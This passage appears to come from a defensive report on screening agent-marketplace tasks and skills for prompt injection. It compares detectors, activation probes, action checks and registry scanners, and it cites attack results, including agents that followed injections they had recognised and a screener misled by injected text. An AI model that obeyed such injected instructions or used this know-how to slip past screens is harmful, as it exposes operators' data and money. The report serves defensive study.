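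Two tests of DataSentinel on AgentDojo gave conflicting results about how it fails. Shi and colleagues found that it flagged only 0.1% of harmless texts but missed 49% of injections. Wang and colleagues found that it cut the share of jobs completed when there was no attack from 81% to 37%, and blamed a high false-positive rate. A false-positive rate of 0.1% could not cause such a large drop. The two groups may have used different versions of the model or different settings, so a marketplace should not rely on either result.

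Honest tasks also contain instructions, so a model trained to be distracted by instructions may fail its check even when a task contains no injection. This seems a more serious problem for a marketplace than for an email assistant, though neither test included job postings.

The method also has a structural weakness, described in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025). The check and the hostile text share one prompt, so the check is not hidden from an attack designed with it in mind. Generating a new random string for every task does not solve this.

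### BrowseSafe++

*BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful recent evidence for marketplaces. The study is by researchers at Purdue University and Perplexity, which makes a browser agent. The screening models were given only a page and a general description of prompt injection. A marketplace could use them in the same way because they did not need the user's task.

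The full benchmark contains 38,675 pairs of web pages. The pages in each pair are identical except that one contains an injection, so a model cannot score well just by recognising suspicious topics or websites. About 32,000 of the injections came from live websites that Perplexity's agent had visited between September 2025 and September 2026. The researchers kept the wording of each injection but rewrote the surrounding page to protect privacy. The pages include forums, shared documents and code repositories, and 1,361 of the pairs are from online marketplaces.

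Chen and colleagues tested sixteen models on 18,350 pages. Each model received every page as HTML (the code behind it), as Markdown (text with simple formatting marks) and as an accessibility tree (the outline that screen-reading software uses). The table shows selected results for Markdown, which is probably the closest of the three to a typical task description. The detection rates are calculated from the published accuracy and false-positive rates.

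| Screening model | Injections caught | Clean pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | About 98% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | About 98% | 19.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | About 97% | 21.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 97% | 15.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | About 94% | 68.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 77% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | About 72% | 28.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | About 16% | 6.5% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard | About 94% | 7.4% |

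BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier trained on other pairs from the same benchmark, had the best overall scores. That training gave it an advantage over the general models, however, and trained classifiers often do much worse on unfamiliar text.

The false-positive rates are the main obstacle. On a marketplace with 50 malicious tasks in 10,000, GPT-6 Astra would catch about 48 at these rates and raise about 1,500 false alarms. If each took two minutes to review, moderators would spend 50 hours on the false alarms alone. Claude Opus 5.5 would catch about 38 malicious tasks and raise about 375 false alarms. BrowseSafe-Guard also has a stricter setting with a false-positive rate of 0.9% on Markdown. Its published score at that setting implies a detection rate of about 84%, so it would catch about 42 malicious tasks and raise about 88 false alarms.

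Real tasks might produce fewer false alarms than this test did. Each clean page is a copy of a page where an injection appeared, so these pages may contain more instructions and odd text than average. But tasks also contain many instructions, and nobody has repeated the test on real tasks.

The detection rates are probably too high, because the benchmark included an injection only if it received at least four of six votes from three language models that judged whether it was real. This rule excludes many attacks that such models often fail to recognise.

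The collection process also provides rare data on a screen in real use. Over about a year, the browser agent's own classifier flagged about 603,000 pages. The language models' votes confirmed injections on about 58,000 pages. Some of those came from a separate search for suspicious phrases, so at most about one in nine of the flagged pages contained a confirmed injection. Perplexity may have set its classifier to be cautious, but precision this low is to be expected when attacks are rare.

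### Refusals, formats and languages

As a screener, Claude Fable 5.1 refused to classify 25% to 30% of pages, depending on the format. On HTML, it refused 42% of the attacked pages but also 18% of the clean ones. If a marketplace counts refusals as flags, the model's false-positive rate on Markdown rises from 8.5% to 20.4%, but if it counts them as passes, many attacks get through.

Chen and colleagues used a large model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check the pages while building the benchmark, apparently including whether the clean ones were harmless. When given the detection prompt, the same model flagged between 21% and 28% of those clean pages.

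The format of the page affected which attacks the models caught. The open model GPT-OSS 20B caught 74% of attacks in its best single format, and 88% when a flag in any of the three formats counted. Counting a flag in any format would also combine the false alarms from all three. A sensible first step is to screen the version of a task that agents receive.

Four models also had to find injections in screenshots, which matters if posters can attach images. The best of them, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, did almost as well on screenshots as on text but flagged 28% of clean pages. GPT-5.4 nano did far worse on images than on text. A version of BrowseSafe-Guard trained on screenshots flagged 6.1% of clean pages, and its overall score was almost the same as the text version's score on Markdown.

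The benchmark covers dozens of languages, although most pages and nearly 90% of injections are in English. In 24% of the pairs, the injection and the page are in different languages, usually an English injection on a non-English page. This mismatch could help a moderator notice an attack. The main scores combine all languages, so they don't measure how well a model would screen tasks in a particular language, such as Russian or Japanese.

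### Speed and cost

Chen and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 pages with the leading general models at $19 to $181. BrowseSafe-Guard, a small classifier, cost about $0.18 per 1,000 pages on a rented graphics processor and took 81 milliseconds per page in Markdown or 213 in HTML.

Many tasks are shorter than web pages, so screening them would cost less. A marketplace that charges even a small fee per task can afford the general models, and the 50 hours of extra moderation would often cost more than the screening. Accuracy on honest tasks is therefore a better reason than price to choose one model over another.

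### Detecting an injection and resisting it

A model that can detect an injection may still follow it. Fifteen of the models also worked as agents on the attacked pages, with tools for sending email, opening links, submitting forms and saving notes. Another model judged that these agents followed the injection 11,035 times in total. In 74% of those cases, the agent's own model had flagged the same page as an attack when screening it.

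Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 20% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 16%, and GPT-6 Astra on 1.6%.

These numbers overstate the harm because the agents had instructions to finish everything without asking for confirmation, and the judge counted even partial progress towards carrying out the injected instruction. In a separate test of seven agents, which counted an attack as successful only if it achieved its whole goal, the original injections succeeded on at most 4% of tasks. Revised versions succeeded far more often, even when a detector screened the pages first.

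This is a reason for a marketplace to run a separate screen, because many operators will use a model that could recognise an injection but is never prompted to look for one. It also means that an operator cannot judge how safely a model will work from its detection score.

### Reading a model's internal signals

Some detectors use a language model's internal values rather than its answer. As the model processes text, each of its layers produces lists of numbers called activations. The model also calculates attention weights, which control how much each token draws on earlier ones. Researchers can read both before the model writes its first word. They often train a probe, a simple classifier that uses activations to predict, for example, whether the text contains an injection.

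Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, compared five such methods on two open models, Qwen3.6 35B and Gemma 4 26B. They gave each model 2,000 texts with injections and 1,000 without. They calculated AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, separately for the attacks that the model followed and those it did not.

| Method | What it reads | Qwen: followed / not followed | Gemma: followed / not followed |
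|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | Whether attention moves away from the trusted instruction | 0.949 / 0.691 | 0.887 / 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | Whether the model has just met an injection | 0.873 / 0.812 | 0.855 / 0.615 |
| Role Confusion | Whether outside text resembles a system message internally | 0.822 / 0.631 | 0.802 / 0.757 |
| J-Lens | Words related to attacks that the activations suggest | 0.753 / 0.850 | 0.519 / 0.788 |
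| PIShield | Whether an injection is present | 0.637 / 0.898 | 0.821 / 0.980 |

PIShield and J-Lens were better at detecting attacks that failed, while the other three were better at detecting attacks that succeeded. Gupta and Tembey suggest that a model may clearly recognise an obvious injection and reject it, whereas a subtle one may produce weaker signs of recognition but affect the response more. This fits the BrowseSafe++ finding that recognising an injection is different from resisting it.

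The pattern holds in both models, but the explanation is tentative. The successful attacks may also differ from the failed ones in length, wording or source, and the researchers had replaced some failed attacks with strengthened versions. They also adapted the methods to one prompt format. J-Lens also used part of the model's response, so in this test it did not run entirely before the model answered.

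These methods need full access to the model's internals, which companies do not normally give outside users of their commercial models. A marketplace could run an open model on its own computers and read that model's internal signals as it processes each task. This might help detect an injection, but it could not show whether the injection would control a worker's agent, which may run on a different model with different instructions. Attention Tracker measures attention to a trusted instruction, so the marketplace would also have to invent one.

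### How an injection can mislead the screener

A screening model, like an agent, receives its instructions and the suspicious text in one sequence. A poster can therefore write instructions aimed at the screener as well as at the agent doing the task. Pattern rules do not have this weakness, because they match text without following any instructions in it.

*BioFirewall* (2026), a paper on biosecurity checks for the work of AI agents, tested language models and fixed rules against prompt injection in a small experiment. Injected text changed the verdicts of two open models from blocking to allowing in 8 of 12 trials each. The fixed rules gave the same answer every time because they examined only structured data and did not process the injected instructions. Twelve trials per model are too few for a reliable rate, but they show that injected text can change a model's verdict.

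The results depend heavily on the strength of the attacker. When Shi and colleagues tested PromptArmor against an automated attack tool, only 0.34% of attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues tested an attacker that knew how the defences worked and used a leading model to improve its attempts. This attacker succeeded 93% of the time against PromptArmor and 83% of the time against DataFilter. Wang and colleagues call this an unrealistic but useful worst case. Someone who posts a task would rarely know as much about the screen, but a determined attacker could learn something from which tasks the marketplace accepts.

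The harm a misled screener can do depends on its design. If it has no tools, no secrets and no output except a verdict, the worst result is a wrong verdict, which leaves agents as exposed to the task as they would be without a screen. A filter such as DataFilter carries more risk because it writes the text that agents will read. The models in BrowseSafe++ had to explain each verdict, and an explanation that quotes a malicious task can pass the injection to any other model that reads it.

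## Screening of posted tasks on working platforms

Nobody appears to have published an evaluation of injection screening on a marketplace where agents take work. The closest study covers 303 tasks offered to human workers in February 2026. Seven simple rules caught the abusive tasks with one false alarm, but the researchers wrote the rules after labelling those same tasks, and they observed no injections. Marketplaces publish their policies but not how well they work. Operators must therefore provide much of the protection, and they can do so by limiting an agent's access, requiring confirmation or checking each action against the agent's goal.

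### The RentAHuman study

RentAHuman opened in February 2026 as a marketplace where AI agents can hire people. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 tasks publicly visible on 20 February. One posting can have openings for hundreds of people to do the same task, and the 303 tasks had openings for 12,049 workers in total. The median price was $25 per worker.

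The platform gives each poster an identifier that shows how the task arrived. Of the 303 tasks, 204 came through the website, 52 through the programming interface, and 47 through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to outside tools. About a third therefore came through channels meant for programs. A person can use those channels too, but there were other signs of automation. One account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, and some tasks included instructions to send results to an address that works only on the poster's own computer. The platform nevertheless labelled 300 of the tasks as coming from a human.

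Two coders read every task separately and decided whether it was relevant to security. They disagreed on 24 tasks, discussed them, and counted a task as harmless if they still could not agree. Mehta and Deshkumar report a Cohen's kappa of 0.86, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

That figure is hard to reconcile with 24 disagreements. If each coder marked roughly one task in six as relevant, chance agreement would be about 72% and kappa about 0.7, which is still good agreement.

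The coders sorted the abuse into six classes. Twelve cases involved reconnaissance, eight mass account creation, five social-media manipulation, five referral fraud, four impersonation (for example in job interviews), and one a request for help with a one-time login code. Some labels are debatable. The reconnaissance class includes seven requests to phone a public library and one for photographs of a glacier, and many moderators would have allowed these.

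### What the seven rules caught

The rules combined text patterns with numerical thresholds. Some tasks triggered more than one.

| What the rule looked for | Tasks flagged | Labelled as abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Creating accounts | 8 | 8 |
| Shared login details | 4 | 4 |
| Payment or contact outside the platform | 18 | 18 |
| Getting around login codes | 1 | 1 |
| Confidentiality or impersonation | 2 | 2 |
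| Many workers at a low price | 35 | 34 |
| Social-media following | 5 | 5 |
| Any of the seven | 52 | 51 |

Mehta and Deshkumar give the false-positive rate as under 2% in one place and 0.3% in another. Both figures describe one false alarm, which is 1.9% of the 52 flagged tasks and 0.3% of all 303 tasks. The false-positive rate is usually the share of harmless tasks that are flagged, which here is one in 252, or about 0.4%. Even that is slightly too low, because they did not count obvious tests and spam as false alarms.

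A bigger problem is that the rules had no independent test. Mehta and Deshkumar labeled the tasks, wrote the rules knowing which tasks they had to catch, and then tested the rules on the same tasks. They present labeling first as a protection against circularity, and it did keep the rules from shaping most of the labels. But they re-examined two borderline tasks after the rules had flagged them, and then counted both as abuse. If those two had stayed in the harmless group, there would have been three false alarms, a rate of 1.2%.

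There is also no explanation of why the six classes contain 35 cases when the rules caught 51. No rule was written for reconnaissance, the largest class, so rules written for something else must have caught those tasks.

Precision would be lower than 98% in a marketplace where attacks are rarer than in this sample, in which about one task in six was abusive. With 50 malicious tasks in 10,000, a false-positive rate of 0.4% would produce about 40 false alarms, and precision would be 56% even if the rules caught all 50. The 0.4% rate is based on a single false alarm in 252 tasks, so the true rate could also be about 2%, which would mean about 200 false alarms.

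### What the study can tell an agent marketplace

Mehta and Deshkumar discuss prompt injection only as a theoretical threat. In their scenario, an attacker takes control of someone's agent and uses it to post tasks that hire people for harmful work. On a marketplace where agents are the workers, the injection would be in the task, and the victim would instead be the agent that reads it.

Most of the rules target fraud or work that could get the worker into trouble. None is designed to catch a request for startup instructions, such as the one in the OpenAgents bounties. The rule that produced the most correct flags, 34 of 51, is based on the price and the number of workers. It would do little to catch an injection in an ordinary, well-paid programming job.

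Some rules might do harm if a marketplace for agents copied them. An honest poster may share a test account with a programmer, or ask for the finished code to be delivered to an outside repository. Both could look like the warning signs in the table.

The study does show that simple rules could have found some of the improper requests posted in the platform's first two weeks, because the posters stated them so openly. The platform seems to have had no moderation at that time. One poster asked for 100 new accounts with shared passwords, and the task stayed up for its full term. An agent marketplace may well attract equally blunt requests, and it can catch them with similar rules.

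The study also shows that a poster can benefit before hiring anyone. One researcher applied for a job that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot as proof, but the poster never accepted the application or paid. An injection in a public task can similarly work on an agent that is only looking for jobs.

### What marketplaces ask of posters and agents

A later version of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025), a study of simulated AI labour markets, describes several agent marketplaces that appeared in early 2026, including ClawGig, ClawTasks and WORQ. It finds them more fragile than established freelance sites, with limited verification and basic reputation systems. Its concern is that clients cannot easily find reliable agents, but operators have the same difficulty judging an unknown poster.

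Claw Earn is a marketplace where people and agents post tasks and pay in USDC. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Content & Acceptable Use Policy* bars credential theft and instructions to bypass security, but it does not mention prompt injection or requests for startup instructions.

It also makes agents responsible for declining tasks that appear unlawful or unauthorised. This is reasonable for an open request to steal something, which most current models would refuse, but it is much weaker against injection, because the attack is meant to mislead the same agent that has to notice it.

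Anyone can report a Claw Earn task, and moderators can then hide it from public listings. But AI Agent Store suggests in its technical documentation that agents check for new tasks every one to two minutes, so many agents could read a malicious task before a moderator has seen the report.

A Claw Earn task can also have private instructions and files, which the worker sees only after taking the job and paying a deposit. An operator who approves a job from its public description has therefore not seen everything the agent will read, and the agent has money at risk by the time it reads the rest. AI Agent Store's *Claw Earn Skill* has agents tell their users when a task contains private material. The platform deletes attachments within 30 days of a task's end, which leaves limited time to investigate an injection in one.

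According to AI Agent Store's *Agent Guide*, anyone with a funded cryptocurrency wallet can post tasks or do them. The protections it describes against abuse involve deposits, ratings and refunds. For example, a new worker's deposit is 30% on the first task and falls to 10% after the third. These rules make it expensive to cheat over payment, but they do little to deter a poster who wants an agent's access keys and does not care about the refund.

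Agentalent relies instead on administrators, who review each job before publication and, according to its *Trust & Safety* page, flag misleading requirements, inappropriate tasks and sensitive levels of access. Each job has one of three labels: external only, internal tools or sensitive data. The label gives reviewers some of the context that task text usually lacks. For example, a request for internal files is suspicious in a job labelled external only but makes sense in one that openly requires them.

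Agentalent gives no figures for how many bad jobs its reviewers catch or how many good ones they reject. Its model is also hard to copy on platforms with smaller jobs. Agentalent arranges trials that typically last one or two weeks, so a few minutes of review adds little to the cost of each. On Claw Earn, one agent can hire another for as little as 3 USDC, and the same review could cost more than the job.

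Other advice comes from reviews of the skills that connect agents to marketplaces. ClawHub's OpenTask review and its *Claw Worker*, a review of a skill for the ClawHire marketplace, both advise treating task text as untrusted. *Claw Worker* also tells users to confirm by hand before the agent claims a paid task or transfers a file. The OpenTask review warns that the skill's access tokens carry broad read and write permissions unless the user narrows them. *WORQ*, ClawHub's review of the WORQ skill, recommends a separate wallet with a low balance, a maximum bid and a list of permitted job types. An operator can follow the advice about tokens and wallets in a few minutes, but the advice to treat task text as untrusted is much harder to turn into a setting.

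### Pausing an action or blocking the text

ClickUp, which makes work-management software, uses a different kind of screen. Its agents read tasks, comments, emails and web pages, any of which could contain an injection. When an agent starts on a request, a separate check examines the same content in parallel. The agent can read everything, including content the check flags.

If anything the agent has read in a conversation looks like an injection, the software pauses each consequential action the agent attempts and asks the user to confirm or cancel it. Consequential actions include changing a task, sending a message, contacting an outside service and running code.

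Some agents run on a schedule, with nobody available to answer a confirmation message. The workspace's policy then determines whether the software stops the flagged action or allows it and records the detection for an administrator. Many marketplace agents work unattended, so this policy would matter more for them than the confirmation message. A record helps with an investigation, but a password may already have been stolen by then.

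GitLab, a software development platform, offers a similar choice for the issues and comments that its agents read. GitLab's *Security threats in agentic systems* lists three settings: no scanning, scanning that only logs its results, and scanning that blocks detected attacks. GitLab.com only logs by default, which is a sensible way to learn how often a screen raises false alarms but does not block any attacks.

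A marketplace screen runs before any agent reads the text. *Canary*, from GitHub's research group GitHub Next, describes a screen of this kind. Someone first writes a policy that defines harm for the job. A lightweight check can catch obvious cases, and one or more tightly restricted detectors then decide whether the text is safe enough for a more capable agent to analyse.

GitHub Next illustrates the need for such a gate with an incident known as Clinejection. An AI system that sorted GitHub issues read an injection in an issue's title, which set off a chain of events ending in a compromised release of the coding tool Cline. The release installed a second AI agent on developers' machines, about 4,000 of them according to the title of a report on the incident. The sorting system had to read the title to do its job, so a check at publication would have come at the right time.

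The two designs differ most in the effects of a false alarm. Suppose a screen flags OpenTask's sample documentation job because the project's manual contains example prompts. ClickUp acknowledges that writing about prompts can set off its check, but the user loses only the time it takes to confirm. If a marketplace blocks the job, the poster loses the posting and workers lose the chance to earn 500 USDC. A higher false-positive rate is therefore more acceptable in a check that only pauses actions than in one that blocks tasks.

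ClickUp can do this because it runs the agents and controls their tools. A typical marketplace does neither. It could publish a suspicious task with a warning, but an agent would pause only if its operator's software made it do so. Blocking the task protects every agent, including those whose operators have taken no precautions. ClickUp does not publish a detection rate, so we can't tell which approach stops more attacks.

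### Limiting what an agent can reach

The Frontier Model Forum advises against relying on detection alone and recommends fixed limits outside the model, such as restrictions on tools and network access, which no wording in a task can change. It also uses Willison's idea of the "lethal trifecta", which holds that an agent is most at risk of leaking data when it has access to private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. One proposed safeguard is never to let an agent have all three.

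A marketplace agent has to read strangers' text and send work back to them, so the operator can usually remove only its access to private data. For the documentation job, the agent needs the poster's code and somewhere to write, but not the operator's email, personal files or main wallet. It could work in a separate account or on a separate machine that contains none of these.

An agent's memory needs similar care. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an agent can store an injection and act on it in a later job, long after the original text is gone. ClawHub's advice for the ClawHire skill includes periodically reviewing or deleting saved work and memory logs. Clearing the memory after every job avoids most of the problem, but the agent also loses anything useful it has learned.

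Requiring confirmation for payments and other irreversible actions gives a person the chance to stop a mistake. Users can tire of these requests, however, and the Frontier Model Forum says they may click through without reading, which creates an illusion of oversight. ClickUp tells users that it is safe to confirm if they trust the content. This is reasonable for a colleague's document, but the operator of a marketplace agent often knows nothing about the poster. It is better to judge the action itself. For example, an agent hired to write a manual would be expected to send the poster the finished manual, but not a file of access keys.

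### Checking each action against the goal

Operators can partly automate that judgement. In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Wu and colleagues (2024) proposed checking whether each instruction and action helps with the user's request, instead of whether it looks harmful. Their software uses a language model to extract the user's instructions and keeps them as a list of goals. It then extracts instructions from everything else, including the agent's plans and the text that tools return.

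For each new instruction e, the model gives a score from 0 to 1 for how much it contributes to each of the user's goals, t₁ to tₙ. The software adds up the scores:

C(e) = c(e, t₁) + c(e, t₂) + … + c(e, tₙ)

If the total is zero, the instruction serves none of the goals, so the software warns the agent and reminds it of the user's request. If the agent tries to use a tool for something unrelated, the software blocks the action. A search for free meeting rooms would score highly when the user wants to book one, even though the search doesn't make the booking.

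Jia and colleagues tested Task Shield on AgentDojo with two older OpenAI models. The table shows the results with and without Task Shield for the most effective of the three attacks they tried.

| Agent | Attack success | Jobs completed under attack | Jobs completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 47.7% → 2.1% | 50.1% → 69.8% | 69.1% → 73.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 27.2% → 2.2% | 49.9% → 54.5% | 68.0% → 68.0% |

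These were strong results for 2024, particularly because the agents lost none of their usefulness. But each test ran once, on a single benchmark and with models from one company. Jia and colleagues also acknowledge that attacks adapted to the defence could mislead the scoring model.

A more basic difficulty with marketplace work is that outside text defines the job. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to complete a to-do list, and the agent opens the list and finds instructions to pay a bill and buy groceries. An agent whose only goal is to find paid work and do it is in the same position with every task. A demand for its startup instructions might score above zero simply because the poster lists it as a requirement for payment.

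The check would work better if the operator first approved a specific goal, such as writing documentation for a named project. But many marketplace operators put the agent's goals in its standing instructions, and the Task Shield experiments used only goals from user messages.

### Keeping task text away from the acting agent

GitLab suggests having one agent summarize the untrusted material and a second agent use the summary to post a comment. GitLab presents this as enough to block an injection because the second agent never sees the original, but a summary in ordinary language can still contain a malicious instruction.

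Jacob and colleagues close this gap with type-directed privilege separation. A quarantined agent reads the untrusted text but cannot choose any of the system's actions. It can pass the acting agent only numbers, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list, none of which can carry a written instruction.

To fix a bug, for example, the quarantined agent reads the report and passes on the bug's category, the relevant file and line numbers, and a few other fixed choices. Another agent uses these to write three repair plans. A judge that has seen the report picks one by number, and the acting agent carries it out. In the shopping test, the quarantined agent reduced each customer review to two scores from 0 to 10. In the calendar test, it turned emails into a list of time slots.

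| Agent | Model | Tasks completed with no attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% → 22.4% | 31.7% → 0% |
| Calendar | GPT-4o | 90.0% → 91.0% | 63.0% → 0% |
| Bug fixing | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% → 45.0% | 98.9% → 0% |

Bug fixing is the closest to marketplace work, and the protection reduced the agent's successes there by about a third. Jacob and colleagues attribute this to detail lost from the original report. The 98.9% attack rate does not show that GPT-5.2 would obey a plainly harmful request almost every time, because the injection was a request for an extra file, and a real bug report might include the same request.

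This design would have kept the acting agent from seeing the OpenAgents request for startup instructions, which was in the text of the issues. However, the bug-fixing test assumed that only the report was hostile and that the code repository was safe. On a marketplace, the poster often supplies both. The OpenAgents contributor guide contained hidden comments, which an acting agent would still have read if it opened the guide.

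The method also cannot stop a poster from lying. A false report could direct the agent to the wrong file without containing any instruction. And someone has to decide in advance which choices the quarantined agent may pass on. Doing this for bug fixing alone took considerable testing. An operator whose agent does one kind of job repeatedly might find that worthwhile, but defining the choices would be very difficult for an agent that accepts anything from documentation to market research, because most of what the worker needs for those tasks is in the details of the description.

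### Who is responsible for what

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among five groups. Developers train models to resist injection. Deployers, who provide agents to users, handle sandboxes, permissions, monitoring and logs. Tool providers supply components that others build into their agents. Users decide what to use an agent for and how much access to give it. The last group is third parties whose services agents visit, such as merchants and host sites.

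A marketplace fits best in that last group, for which the brief gives the least advice. The brief mentions only that such sites may be able to detect how much authority an agent has. It does not discuss whether they should check what strangers post, although only a marketplace can remove a malicious task for everyone.

An operator who is both deployer and user has the duties of both. A company may have security staff to set up a sandbox and read the logs. Someone who installs a skill on a laptop to earn money takes on the same duties, probably without knowing it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that users differ in skill and recommends tailoring security guidance to what each group can control.

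By that standard, Claw Earn expects a lot of agents when it makes them responsible for declining improper tasks. Agentalent spreads the burden more widely by requiring every agent to have a verified human operator who accepts legal responsibility for it, and every company that posts a job to name an accountable person with a valid work email. If a job contains an injection, Agentalent knows whom to ask about it, while Claw Earn may have little more than a wallet address.

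## Screening of agent skills on ClawHub

ClawHub, the public registry of skills for the OpenClaw agent, has released far more data about its screening than any task marketplace has. In 2026, researchers found that its scanners often disagree. In one audit, the best of three scanners flagged 61% of the skills that human reviewers said needed a closer look, and 19% of those they said did not. These figures are only a rough guide to prompt injection in tasks, because many skills include code and the reviewers judged every kind of risk.

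### How skills compare with tasks

A skill is a folder whose main file, SKILL.md, contains instructions in ordinary language. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of OpenClaw and the chip company NVIDIA, explains that an agent loads the whole file into its context when the skill's description seems useful for a job. The agent is supposed to follow these instructions, as it is with a task, so a screen cannot flag them all.

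An operator can read a skill's listing and audit before installing it, but the agent may then use the skill for months, so one harmful skill can affect many jobs. An agent looking for work may read dozens of tasks that its operator never sees, though most tasks stop mattering once someone has done them.

Skills also come with code more often than a typical task description does. In March 2026, *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found at least one script in 44% of 16,755 ClawHub skills. Koc and colleagues found code files in only 10% of 67,453 skills at the end of May, and about 80% had no files besides SKILL.md. The two figures may not be quite comparable, because the registry had grown fourfold in between and the later figure covers only the files that the researchers exported for release. In both datasets, most skills were text without code.

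Few people seem to read ClawHub skills closely. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) counted 65,175 listings on 22 June, almost twice as many as in March. Of these, 78% had neither a star nor a comment, so there is no public sign that anything but the scanners has checked them. Xiong and Zhang also used text-matching rules and found signs of privileged access, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the skills they could read.

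### How ClawHub screens a skill

An early audit of ClawHub by Koi, a security company, found 341 malicious skills among 2,857. In February 2026, OpenClaw began sending skills to VirusTotal, a service that checks files with dozens of antivirus programs. This followed reports of hundreds of malicious skills circulating undetected, according to Underhill (2026) in *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace*.

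According to the steps OpenClaw published, its software packs a skill's files into one archive and calculates a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any file changes. If VirusTotal has already analysed an archive with that hash, ClawHub uses the existing result. Otherwise it uploads the archive to VirusTotal, where a Gemini model summarises what the skill does, starting with SKILL.md and then the scripts it refers to. The model checks for downloads of outside code, use of sensitive data, and instructions that could push an agent into unsafe behaviour.

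Based on the result, ClawHub automatically approved benign skills, left suspicious ones available with a warning, and blocked downloads of malicious ones.

OpenClaw warned that this screening has limits because a skill could tell an agent in plain language to do harm without matching any virus signature. It added that "a carefully crafted prompt injection payload won't show up in a threat database".

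In June, OpenClaw announced a fuller pipeline that checks each new version of a skill before it enters the catalogue. Three scanners examine it first. Koc and colleagues describe each scanner's coverage and weaknesses.

| Scanner | What it examines | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | Patterns in text and code, such as dangerous commands, exposed passwords and untrusted download sources | Whether the behaviour suits the skill's purpose |
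| VirusTotal | Bundled files, checked with about 70 antivirus engines and reputation services | Excessive access and poorly disclosed behaviour |
| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata | Known malware, and what the code does when it runs |

SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner for skills, combines fixed rules with a language model. It is the part of the pipeline most relevant to task text. ClawHub's *Failure Analysis Report*, the audit page of one skill, lists patterns that SkillSpector checks for, including instruction override, hidden instructions and commands that send data out.

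A language-model judge called ClawScan then receives all three results, along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and returns a verdict of clean, suspicious or malicious. A SkillSpector warning cannot block a skill by itself. In one case SkillSpector produced 173 findings, but ClawScan rated the skill suspicious rather than malicious.

OpenClaw has kept changing the pipeline. In July, its guide to the results, *Security Audits*, listed SkillSpector, VirusTotal and ClawScan's risk analysis. By September, OpenClaw had added A.I.G, a scanner from the Chinese company Tencent that looks for vulnerability patterns in agent instructions. By late November, it no longer listed VirusTotal as part of the public audit. All the studies below measured earlier versions of the pipeline, so the error rates they report may not hold for the current one.

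The audit mainly checks whether a skill's name, summary, requested access and contents are consistent. A skill that publishes blog posts needs access to an account, and ClawHub does not treat that as suspicious if the author discloses it. The audit separately assigns a risk level based on how much power the skill has. A useful publishing skill can therefore get a "review" status and a medium risk level without ClawHub accusing its author of anything. OpenClaw tells users that even a "pass" is no guarantee.

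### Scanning again after publication

In February OpenClaw also said it would rescan every active skill daily. Rescanning an unchanged file can give a different result because antivirus companies keep adding signatures for newly discovered malware. An author who thinks a scanner is wrong can also ask for a rescan, according to OpenClaw's *Security + Moderation*.

ClawHub also checks publishers daily for signs of abuse, according to OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety*. An account that reaches the threshold for a possible ban can receive an automatic warning. If it is still over the threshold at the next eligible scan after a deadline, ClawHub may act against it automatically. Weaker signals do not trigger automatic penalties. Users can also report a listing, and moderators can hide it during a review and restore it if the flag was wrong.

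Daily rescans suit skills better than tasks, because many agents may read a task within minutes of its posting. A later scan could still help if the marketplace records which accounts opened each task, because the marketplace could then warn the operators of those agents.

### How much the scanners overlap

Koc and colleagues compared the three scanners on the 67,453 skills in their snapshot. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. The last three columns show how often each scanner flagged skills, broken down by ClawScan's verdict.

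| Scanner | All skills flagged | Of "clean" skills | Of "suspicious" skills | Of "malicious" skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 7.7% | 4.4% | 12.7% | 72.8% |
| Static analysis | 6.6% | 3.2% | 12.0% | 12.6% |
| SkillSpector | 48.7% | 32.7% | 75.3% | 6.8% |

A little over half of the skills (35,600) were flagged by at least one of the three scanners, but only 468, or 0.69% of the total, were flagged by all three. Of the flagged skills, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner. OpenClaw had expected the results to mostly overlap, but concluded that they "barely overlap at all".

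That is somewhat too strong. SkillSpector flagged nearly half the registry, while each of the others flagged less than 8%. Even if the other two had flagged only skills that SkillSpector also flagged, at least 70% of flagged skills would have had a single flag. SkillSpector flagged 79% of the skills that static analysis flagged and 63% of those that VirusTotal flagged, compared with 49% of all skills. The scanners agreed on 468 skills, nearly three times the roughly 167 that unrelated scanners with the same flag rates would have agreed on by chance. They agree more than the headline figures suggest, but much too little for one to replace the others.

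The scanners may disagree because they look for different things, as Koc and colleagues argue. VirusTotal mostly finds known malware in bundled files. SkillSpector's most common warning, given to 9,641 skills, is that a skill may have more access than it needs. Its second most common, given to 5,084, is that a tool's description might mislead an agent. Misleading descriptions are close to prompt injection, but ClawScan later rated about a third of those 5,084 skills clean.

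Warnings about sending data elsewhere were slightly more common among clean skills than suspicious ones. Skills often have a legitimate reason to send data, as when an email summariser delivers its summaries. Legitimate tasks on a marketplace would also trigger these warnings, since nearly every job ends with the agent sending something to the poster.

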